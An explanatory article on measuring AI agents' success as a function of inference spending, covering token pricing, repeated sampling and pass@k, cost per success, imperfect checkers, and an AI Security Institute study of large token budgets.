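# Cost-adjusted capability curves for AI agents: success as a function of inference spending

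## What it means to plot an agent's success against spending

A capability curve plots how well an AI agent performs against how much it may spend. Most evaluations report one figure, for example that an agent solves 55% of a set of tasks. A capability curve shows how that percentage changes with the budget, for example at $1, $10 and $100 a task. This matters in practice because today's agents can work on a problem for hours and often do better when someone pays for the extra work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its paper *More compute, more capability* (2026) concludes that if the curve is still rising at the end of a test, the score is only a minimum for what the model can do.

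An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, with tools and with little human help along the way. The model itself only reads and writes text. The software around it supplies the tools, keeps a memory and feeds results back, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software scaffolding; the usual short form is scaffold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the loop as the defining feature: an agent acts, sees what happened and can change its approach, whereas a model that answers a single prompt cannot. (That paper uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop. Other authors use the two words more loosely.)

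A run is one complete attempt at a task. It ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, most commonly a token budget, which caps how much text the agent can read and write during the run. Agents do not always use most of their budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens, and many reached the limit, but one agent mistook a workload of millions of items for one of 49, submitted 49 answers and stopped with about 4.95 million tokens unused.

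### From tokens to dollars

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, at rates that depend on the kind of token. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company bills these reasoning tokens as output even though the customer never sees them. Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and can reuse. The provider charges much less for them, but the customer pays a little extra when new text first goes into the cache.

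The table gives prices from the autumn of 2026, in dollars per million tokens, for OpenAI's flagship (from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) and Claude Opus 5.5 (from Anthropic's *Pricing*).

| Kind of token | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, not cached | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Input, written to the cache | $12.50 | $5.00 |
| Input, read from the cache | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Output, including reasoning | $50.00 | $20.00 |

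The cost of a run is the sum of the number of tokens of each kind times the rate for that kind. Output makes up most of the cost of a short session. Anthropic gives the example of an hour of coding on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs 20 cents, the output 30 cents and the session hosting 8 cents, for a total of 58 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to about 43 cents.

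Long runs look quite different because in a typical scaffold the model re-reads the run's whole history at every step. In an invented run of 100 steps on GPT-6 Astra, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by the model. The history ends up 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 200,000 tokens, or 10.1 million in total. Reading them all at the full input price would cost $101. With caching, the 9.9 million re-read tokens cost $9.90, the 200,000 new ones cost $2.50, and the 50,000 that the model wrote cost another $2.50. The run costs $14.90, and two-thirds of that is for re-reading.

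Real runs follow this pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending as it fixed bugs in real software, and found that cache reads were the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which the model read 15.3 billion tokens and wrote 20 million, and estimates that caching cut the bill by 88.6%.

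Token counts are a poor measure of what an agent costs to run. They vary even for the same text, since Anthropic's newer models split a passage into about 30% more tokens than its older ones did. A model with a higher price per token can also be cheaper to use. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which has agents learn unfamiliar environments, Kimi K3 had higher token prices than Claude Sonnet 5 but cost less per episode in the same scaffold and scored better. It cost less partly because it used 0.56 million tokens, compared with Sonnet's 0.73 million. Cutting the text an agent reads can even raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

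Dollars are what a user cares about, but they depend on current prices and on how quickly the user needs the result. OpenAI charges half price for GPT-6 Astra in batch jobs and double in fast mode, so the same tokens can cost four times as much in fast mode as in a batch job. Some evaluators instead limit elapsed time or the number of steps. Others count attempts, which is simple but rather crude, since Bai and colleagues found that agents' runs on the same task differed by up to 30 times in tokens. Tokens are suitable for describing a model's behaviour, and dollars for describing a market offer on a certain date. For some work, the dollar figure must also include other costs, such as the price of the experiments an agent runs or the wages of the person who checks its answers.

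### The curve and its two readings

Let x be the amount spent and s(x) the score the agent reaches with it. The score can be the share of tasks solved, the chance of solving one task, or a mark on a continuous scale. The inverse, s⁻¹(q), is the smallest amount at which the agent reaches a score of q. If the agent never reaches q, the inverse is undefined there.

Here are two invented agents on the same set of tasks.

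| Budget per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Agent B | 10% | 30% | 55% | 70% |

Comparing scores at fixed spending means comparing the agents within one column. Agent A is ahead at $1 and at $10, so an evaluator who tested only up to $10 would call it the better agent. Agent B leads by 10 points at $100 and by 25 points at $1,000.

Comparing spending at a fixed score means picking a percentage and finding the cheapest column in which each agent reaches it. A score of 30% costs $1 with A and $10 with B. A score of 45% costs $100 with A and perhaps $40 with B, if B's curve climbs evenly between the columns. A score of 55% costs $100 with B, and A doesn't reach it at any spending level in the table. This comparison is useful to someone who wants to know what a given capability would cost, while someone with a fixed budget needs to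 compare the scores within one column.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, which gave four open models between 64 and 4,096 tokens to answer each question. On school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS was clearly ahead from 1,024 tokens upwards and ended near 95%. The test used small budgets and single answers, whereas an agent may work for an hour. It also marked every unfinished answer as wrong, which penalises models that think at length. On a harder set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS had the best overall score at 4,096 tokens, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems that all four models had finished. Counting unfinished answers as failures is fair for anyone who has to work within the limit, but the resulting scores are weaker evidence of which model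 reasons better.

A whole curve can be measured without a separate set of runs for each budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the agent one large budget, run it several times on each task, and record the token count at which each run first produces a correct answer. The height of the curve at x tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. A later mistake does not cancel an earlier success, so the curve can never fall. Real performance sometimes does fall as the budget grows. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and the test, went from right to wrong at some larger budget, even after they excluded answers that the limit had cut off. The method also assumes that an agent with a small budget would start out just as an agent with a large one does, which is doubtful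 if the agent knows its budget.

Most of these graphs show spending on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies it by ten. A plateau is a stretch where further spending adds almost nothing, as it does for Agent A from $100 onwards. McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak when the curve, over the last doubling before the limit, rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They warn that a plateau may come from the test, for instance from a cap on the number of steps, rather than from the model.

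Another summary of a model's ability is its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The time horizon also depends on the budget, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the measured horizon.

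### Ways to spend more

An evaluator can increase spending, x, in several ways, and their benefits differ. The simplest is to let the agent run longer, which gives it time to explore, test its work and fix its mistakes. Once the run's history exceeds the model's context window, the scaffold has to replace the older part with a summary.

Another way to spend more is to have the model reason more at each step. OpenAI offers five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from "low" to "max". The benefit of a higher level varies a lot from model to model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 agent tasks at low, medium and high settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% at low to 55.9% at high, with nearly all of the gain coming between medium and high. GPT-5.4's score rose from 57.8% to 60.2% while its output more than doubled, and it scored slightly higher at medium than at high.

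A user can also have the agent start over after a failure, or run several attempts in parallel and keep one. Retries take more time but stop at the first success, whereas parallel attempts take no longer than a single attempt but the user pays for all of them. Both methods require a way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

A curve therefore describes an agent together with a way of spending. It shows how success changes when the agent is *permitted* to spend more, which is different from comparing runs that happened to be cheap with runs that happened to be expensive. Bai and colleagues made the second comparison, with four runs of the same agent on each problem. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and the expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This shows that much of the money in a long run can go on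 unproductive work. It doesn't show that a bigger budget is useless, because an agent that gets stuck spends more as a result, and a lower limit would not have got it unstuck.

### Three events behind one change in a score

If an evaluator reported a score of 30% for an agent last year and 55% this year, a reader cannot tell from the scores alone which of three very different things happened.

A score may be higher because the evaluator spent more. Agent B scores 30% at $10 and 55% at $100 with the same model at the same prices, so the tenfold increase in budget produces the whole gain and moves the agent along its curve.

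The same work may also have become cheaper. If B's costs fall to a tenth, $10 buys what $100 used to buy, and every figure in B's row moves one column to the left. In symbols, the new s(x) equals the old s(10x). A tenfold price cut has this effect, and so does a model that needs a tenth of the tokens. However, a price cut shifts only a curve plotted in dollars, not one plotted in tokens.

The remaining possibility is that a new model reaches a success rate that the old one didn't reach at any budget, so the curve rises. If a successor to agent A scores 55% at $10, that is a new capability, because A levelled off at 45% and more spending or cheaper tokens would not have got it to 55%. If a successor to B gets the same result, the new model may only have lowered the price, because the old B could already score 55% for $100. Telling these cases apart requires the old model's curve at high budgets,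 and even that curve covers only the budgets that someone tried.

AISI sorts the gains of newer models in a similar way. If a model is more efficient, it uses fewer tokens for the same task, which moves the curve to the left. If it has greater reach, it can complete harder tasks than before, which raises the curve. If it is more reliable, it succeeds in a larger share of attempts. This also raises the curve, but it is harder to classify, because users who can recognise a good answer could have got some of the same reliability by retrying with an older model.

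A user who can spend $10 a task but wants the 70% success rate that B reaches at $1,000 faces a cost barrier, which a hundredfold fall in price would remove. A user who wants 80% is worse off, because B has not reached 80% at any price in the table, and cheaper tokens help only if B's curve keeps rising beyond $1,000. Whether high cost is a lasting limit or only a delay depends on whether the curve is still rising at budgets few people can afford, and on how fast the price of a fixed score falls.

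## Repeated sampling: what retries and best-of-n buy

Repeated sampling means setting a model the same task many times and keeping one of its answers. Researchers understand it better than most ways of spending on inference, because attempts are easy to count and, when they are independent, the arithmetic is simple. An early demonstration is *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, wrote up to a million programs for each problem but could submit only ten, because contests penalise wrong submissions.

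The results therefore depended heavily on how AlphaCode chose the ten programs to submit. It first ran every program on the few example tests printed with the problem, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. It then ran the survivors on extra inputs written by another model and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Programs in the large groups were more likely to be correct, because correct programs tend to behave alike while incorrect ones can fail in many ways.

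The best version of the system solved 21.0% of one problem set with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. The first two tenfold increases added 5.2 and 5.6 points, and the last added 2.4. Li and colleagues warn that the costs "quickly become prohibitive". They also found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so a better model can reach the same solve rate with far fewer samples.

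### Coverage

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ordinary models and a wider range of tasks in *Large Language Monkeys*. Two of their five task sets were mathematics word problems, one at school level and one harder. Another contained mathematics problems in the formal language Lean, whose proof checker can confirm a proof mechanically. The other two were AlphaCode's contest problems and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, each with a suite of tests. The team made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where they made 250 because each attempt is a whole agent run.

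The study's main measure was coverage (usually called pass@k in programming), the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had a coverage of 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some weak models gained far more in relative terms. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on the harder word problems. But no Pythia model solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts, so retries do not help where the chance of success is practically zero.

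Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, with the same scaffold for every model.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Cost per attempt | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts with the weakest model solved more issues than one attempt with either of the others, at less than a third of the cost. More attempts with a weaker model aren't always the better choice, however. With total computing power held equal, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model always beat the 70-billion-parameter version on three of the task sets, but the larger model nearly always did better on contest problems. The models and prices are long out of date, but the method of comparison still applies.

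The growth of coverage was regular enough for Brown and colleagues to fit a formula to it:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and task set, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The two SWE-bench Lite figures, 15.9% and 56%, give a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The formula then predicts about 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.62% in the table, and about 70% for 2,500 attempts, which is 14 points above the 56% figure for ten times the money. The fit was poor for some models, particularly on the Lean problems, so this extrapolation is only a rough guide.

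Estimating coverage takes some care. An evaluator who makes N attempts at a task and sees C successes might put C/N into a formula for k attempts, but the result is too low on average. Brown and colleagues use an estimator that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, which averages this quantity over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts, drawn from the N, that contain no success. With ten attempts and two successes, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%. The estimator works only up to k = N. If a task has no success in N attempts, the estimate is zero, but more attempts might still have produced a success.

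### Why the curve is so slow

The simpler formula is the one for independent retries. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

On a single task, the chance of at least one success can rise very quickly with repeated attempts. With p at 50%, nine attempts leave a failure rate of 0.2%. Coverage over a whole task set climbs slowly, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalyzed the data from *Large Language Monkeys* and confirmed that failure falls exponentially on each problem taken alone. The average failure rate falls more slowly because of a tail of very hard tasks. The easy tasks are solved after a few attempts, and further progress depends on tasks where p is one in a hundred or one in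 ten thousand.

Suppose, for example, that p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. Each task's failure rate falls exponentially with k, but the average needs about ten times as many attempts for each tenfold cut in failures. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. For large k, the negative logarithm of coverage falls in proportion to k^(−b), where b > 0, if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it does. Without such a tail, failures disappear faster than any power law.

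An evaluator can use this result to forecast the curve by estimating how p varies between tasks. On synthetic data, this method recovered the exponent with roughly a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. The result also suggests that a fitted law describes the model and the task set together rather than the model alone, so adding a few dozen very hard tasks would change it.

### What a success costs

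Coverage does not account for cost. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) calculate the cost per success by dividing the cost of an attempt, c, by its probability of success, p. The formula is c/p because a user who retries until an attempt succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average. If p is zero, the cost per success is infinite.

In an invented example, separate from the earlier tables, agent A costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while agent B costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. A's cost per success is $2.50 and B's is $5. For $4, a user can run B once or A eight times. At least one of A's eight attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^8, about 83%, so with a perfect checker, which always tells a right answer from a wrong one, A slightly beats B's 80%. A also costs less, because a user who stops at the first success spends only $2.08 on average.

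All this assumes that A has a 20% chance on every task. Suppose instead that A succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its score on a single attempt is still 20%, but eight attempts now solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, about 49% in all, and no budget will take A past 50%. An evaluator who runs each task once can't distinguish these cases. Four attempts per task would give a coverage of 59% if A has the same chance on every task and 44% if it can solve only half of them.

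For the same reason, cost per success should be calculated task by task. In the mixed case, it is $1.25 on half the tasks and infinite on the rest, so the overall figure of $2.50 describes neither half. Erol and colleagues calculate it per problem, then assign each problem to whichever model or human expert has the lowest cost per success. They assume the expert is nearly always right, so the expert's cost per success is just the fee. They call the average of these lowest costs over all problems the frontier cost-of-pass. It stays finite because a person can take the problems that no model solves.

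On this measure, the best model depends heavily on the task. For two-digit addition, a small Llama model with an expert in reserve cost about 0.005 cents per problem, whereas OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, cost 1.9 cents. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the average cost was $15.33 with the same small model, because the expert had to do much of the work, and $2.03 with o3-mini. These figures are optimistic for a real user, because the calculation assumes that the cheapest option for each problem is already known, and finding it also costs money.

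### Log failure per dollar

Cost per success is a suitable measure for a user who will keep paying until the task is done. Many users have a fixed budget and want the best chance of success within it. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) work out what such a user should do.

Suppose that several agents are available for one task. Agent i costs cᵢ per attempt and succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the user runs it kᵢ times. The chance that everything fails is a product:

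(1 − p₁)^k₁ · (1 − p₂)^k₂ · …

The user wants this as small as possible while the total cost, k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + …, stays within the budget. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

k₁ ln(1 − p₁) + k₂ ln(1 − p₂) + …

Each attempt by agent i costs cᵢ and adds ln(1 − pᵢ), a negative number, to the log of the probability that every attempt fails. A dollar spent on agent i therefore adds ln(1 − pᵢ)/cᵢ, however much the user has already spent, so the whole budget should go to the agent for which this amount is lowest. This rule holds only for budgets that are large compared with the price of one attempt, because nobody can buy a fraction of an attempt.

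Log failure per dollar is −0.446 for Agent A and −0.402 for Agent B, so A is again better, but only slightly, whereas its cost per success was half of B's. The two measures agree when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p, but they diverge for reliable agents and can even rank agents differently. If B's price fell to $3.50, its log failure per dollar would be −0.460, better than A's. Seven attempts by A for the same $3.50 would succeed 79% of the time, just short of B's 80%. A's cost per success would still be much lower, because A often succeeds on an early attempt and leaves the rest of the money unspent. Cost per success is therefore the measure to use if the user keeps the unspent money, and log failure per dollar is the one to use if not.

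The proof also assumes that p is fixed and known for the task at hand. Dong and Shigida note that a mixture of agents can do better than any single one over a set of varied tasks. Suppose each task gets two attempts by the mixed version of Agent A and, if both fail, one by B at its original price of $4. If B has an 80% chance on every task, this solves 86% of tasks at an average cost of $3.62, compared with 80% at $4 for B alone.

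Dong and Shigida then tested the trade-off on 216 problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. They compared three ways of spending up to $2 per problem: asking the model repeatedly for a complete solution without tools, running SWE-agent once, and splitting the budget between three shorter SWE-agent runs. SWE-agent is a widely used scaffold, and here it gave the model a terminal for writing and testing code. Repeated sampling solved more problems than either SWE-agent setup at every level of spending, for all the models they tried and in all three difficulty divisions. It also solved more in a second comparison, which limited each problem to 50 model calls instead of $2.

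Re-reading partly explains this, because it made an agent's cost grow almost with the square of the number of calls, even with caching. Agents also wasted effort. When a language model reviewed the failed runs, the most common weakness it listed was an algorithm too slow for the problem, and the next was repeatedly trying small variations on an idea that didn't work.

An agent's run can therefore be too long. If log failure per dollar is best at some cap on the cost of an attempt, a user with more money should buy more attempts at that cap rather than raise it. Dong and Shigida report that the best cap was finite in their experiment, but the evidence is thin because it comes from plots for individual problems. The broader result rests on one scaffold and on self-contained puzzles, which a model can solve without exploring, whereas fixing a bug in a large codebase requires exploration. AISI's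 comparison of one long run with several short ones covers more interactive tasks. The experiment also gave every method free oracle feedback, which plain repetition depends on, because the Codeforces judge reported whether each submitted answer was correct.

### When the checker is imperfect

Best-of-n means making n attempts and keeping the one that a selection rule ranks highest. How much it gains depends on the rule. Brown and colleagues had no automatic checker for their word problems, so they tried majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and a reward model, a model trained to score answers. On the harder problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The share that the best selection method answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The selection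 methods levelled off at around 100 attempts (the paper's abstract says "several hundred").

If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more samples to a majority vote makes the wrong result more certain. Voting can make a model that is usually right almost always right, but it can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. A reward model could in principle spot that rare answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the correct answer to school-level problems, and over 90% of them also had sound reasoning, which a better checker could have detected.

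Voting also looks bad on cost per success. Erol and colleagues found that votes of three or four brought no saving on any of their six task sets. Voting can't bring a saving when every attempt costs the same. A vote can be right only if at least one of the n attempts is, and the chance of that is less than n times p, the success rate of a single attempt. Voting therefore multiplies the cost by n and the success rate by less than n, which makes it an expensive way to produce correct answers for someone who can already recognise them. Someone who can't recognise them also can't stop at the first success, and may gladly pay three times as much for an answer that is more often right.

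Majority voting improves accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions it answered by looking up information. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.4% on a set of multi-step questions, but only from 62.2% to 63.3% on a fact-checking set. In both cases it used about three times as many tokens as a single run. Another method, in which the agent criticises its own failed run and tries again, reached 78.4% on the fact-checking set. Simhadri notes that this figure overstates the accuracy to expect in real use, because the test stopped the retries as soon as the answer matched the answer key.

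Software tests judge each answer separately, so they can pick out a rare success, but they make mistakes. A false negative, where the tests reject a correct program, mostly just leads to extra attempts. False positives, where they accept a wrong one, are more serious because they limit accuracy at any budget, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If an attempt is correct with probability p and wrong but accepted with probability f, a user who retries until the tests accept something gets a correct answer p/(p + f) of the time. More attempts raise the chance that the tests accept something, but they don't change that fraction.

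Suppose 5% of Agent A's attempts at any task are wrong answers that pass the check. The table shows the results of allowing up to eight attempts.

| Agent A, up to eight attempts | Correct answer | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task, perfect checker | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| 40% on half the tasks, perfect checker | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| 20% on every task, 5% false positives | 72% | 18% | 10% |
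| 40% on half the tasks, 5% false positives | 44% | 22% | 34% |

With the imperfect checker, A no longer beats a single attempt by B, even when all tasks are equally hard. In the last row, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with every retry, from a fifth after one attempt to a third after eight. With unlimited attempts it would reach 56%, because every task that A can't solve would eventually yield a wrong answer that passes the checker.

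Stroebl and colleagues observed the same accumulation in practice. They drew at least 200 programs per task from a range of models on HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises. HumanEval's ordinary tests served as the checker, and a much larger hidden set of tests showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false positives, and even with an infinite budget, some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one the checker accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even though attempts were free. For some models and penalties, the best number was zero.

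Any checker that accepts some wrong answers puts a ceiling on the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. That follows from arithmetic, but the ceiling's height has to be measured, and Stroebl and colleagues measured it on simple exercises with patchy tests written by people. A few tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. False positives also built up much faster for some models than for others, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues could not identify. A proof checker imposes no such ceiling. In other fields, spending on better tests can be worth more than spending on further attempts.

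When Brown and colleagues report 56% on SWE-bench Lite, they count a bug as fixed if the project's tests pass, and they use the same tests to choose the winning attempt. They found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, though excluding those problems changed the results little. An incorrect program that passes inadequate tests still counts as a success, and making 250 attempts raises the chance of producing one.

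### At least once, or every time

Coverage counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. Some uses require success on every attempt, which has probability p^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. Agent B, with an 80% success rate per attempt, is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts but has only a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight.

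Variation between tasks pushes the two measures in opposite directions. If B always solved 80% of the tasks and never solved the rest, it would score 80% on both measures after eight attempts. Retries would then be pointless, but a user who knew which tasks B solved could rely on it completely for those.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure when a checker is good and a failed attempt does no harm beyond its cost, as in the search for a proof or a faster version of a program. A high pass@k is weak evidence that an agent can issue refunds or change a live database without supervision. The agent needs to be right every time in such work, because each mistake has consequences before anyone can pick the best attempt.

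An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs to break into a system only once, and can usually tell reliably whether an attempt worked. To assess that danger, an evaluator should measure success over many attempts, at a budget the attacker could afford. The defence has to block every attempt, and a safeguard that blocks 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of blocking a hundred in a row. If the first failed attempt raises an alarm and locks the attacker out, the evaluator should use the success rate of a single attempt instead.

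## The UK AI Security Institute's test of seven benchmarks at large token budgets

A larger token budget lets an agent continue the work it has already done, whereas a retry starts the task again. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the larger budget helps. They tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same simple scaffold, which lets a model reason, call a tool, read the result and repeat.

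The tasks came from five benchmarks. In TerminalBench 2.0 (86 tasks), the agent does jobs on a computer by typing commands, and in SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks), it changes real software. FrontierMath (12 problems) covers expert-level mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam (100 questions) tests expert knowledge in many fields. In the hard part of HealthBench (100 conversations), the agent gives medical advice, which a language model marks against criteria that doctors wrote. The agent had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, but could run code on the other three. A run could use up to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the others.

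These budgets count everything the model reads or writes, including the history it re-reads at each step, so 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a step. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote.

The agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each one, the agent received a prompt to refine the answer or try something quite different. If it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, a second language model ended the run. Each agent ran ten times on every task, five with oracle feedback and five without. With feedback, the agent was told whether each submission was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. Without feedback, it was told only that the scaffold had saved its answer.

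McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from earlier AISI tests on 71 short hacking challenges and one long simulated attack on a company network. Those tests used a different set of models and always included oracle feedback, so their results appear in the capability curves but not in the feedback comparisons.

### How one long run stands in for many budgets

Each run counts as a success from the token at which it first gives a correct answer, and the curve is the average over all runs. On HealthBench, where answers can earn partial credit, a run counts as zero until it reaches its highest score.

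Suppose an agent makes five runs at one task with 10 million tokens each. Four runs first produce a correct answer after 0.5, 2, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve jumps to 20% at 0.5 million tokens, 40% at 2 million, 60% at 3 million and 80% at 8 million.

The 60% success rate at 3 million tokens comes from agents that had a budget of 10 million and happened to finish early. An agent that knew it had only 3 million might explore less, submit a rough answer sooner and do better than 60%. Any improvement would depend on how well agents manage a budget, which they currently do badly.

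In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models solve a box-pushing puzzle, answer search questions, fix software bugs and run a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model how much more it would need to spend. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that were going to fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that did the tasks well were only slightly better at estimating.

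Even these poor estimates could help reduce token use. Stopping the agent as soon as it called a task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Lin and colleagues asked models for estimates but didn't let them act on the answers. *Agent in a Bottle* reports how agents behaved when they knew their token limit. The agents could check their remaining tokens at any time, yet 21 of the 60 runs hit the limit of 5 million, eight of them without producing the required output file. The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the same stated limit but let the agents overrun it. Claude Opus 5's score for recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where guessing earns 0.5, but most of the other weak results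 stayed weak. The number of runs that scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering items one at a time fell only from 48 to 47 of the 60.

Today's agents mostly ignore their budgets, so they behave much the same whether the budget is large or small. Cutting off a long run is therefore a fair substitute for running the agent on a small budget. If agents learn to plan around their budgets, the substitute will become less accurate, and the left end of the curve will understate what they can do with little money.

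### What the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own token limit with that at the limit other evaluators usually set. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they converted published limits on minutes or steps into tokens. Those limits vary widely, and the table measures gains from the top of the range. Gains are in percentage points (on HealthBench, in the benchmark's own points), and the figure after ± is the spread across models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits.

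| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

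The gain on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differed greatly between models, with a spread almost as large as the gain itself. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems. These are public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that they may have been in the newer models' training data.

TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points when the token budget grew by 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, that is almost as steep as the rise on FrontierMath. This rate is uncertain because it extrapolates from a short stretch of the curve, but the small raw gain doesn't show that further spending has stopped helping.

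In its blog post on the study, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or a number of points. The table leaves out nearly all of this gain because it occurs below the table's starting budgets. For TerminalBench, 1 million is arguably a better starting point than 7.3 million, which corresponds to the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours. The median task has a limit of 15 minutes.

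McFadyen and colleagues' test for a plateau uses the growth over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

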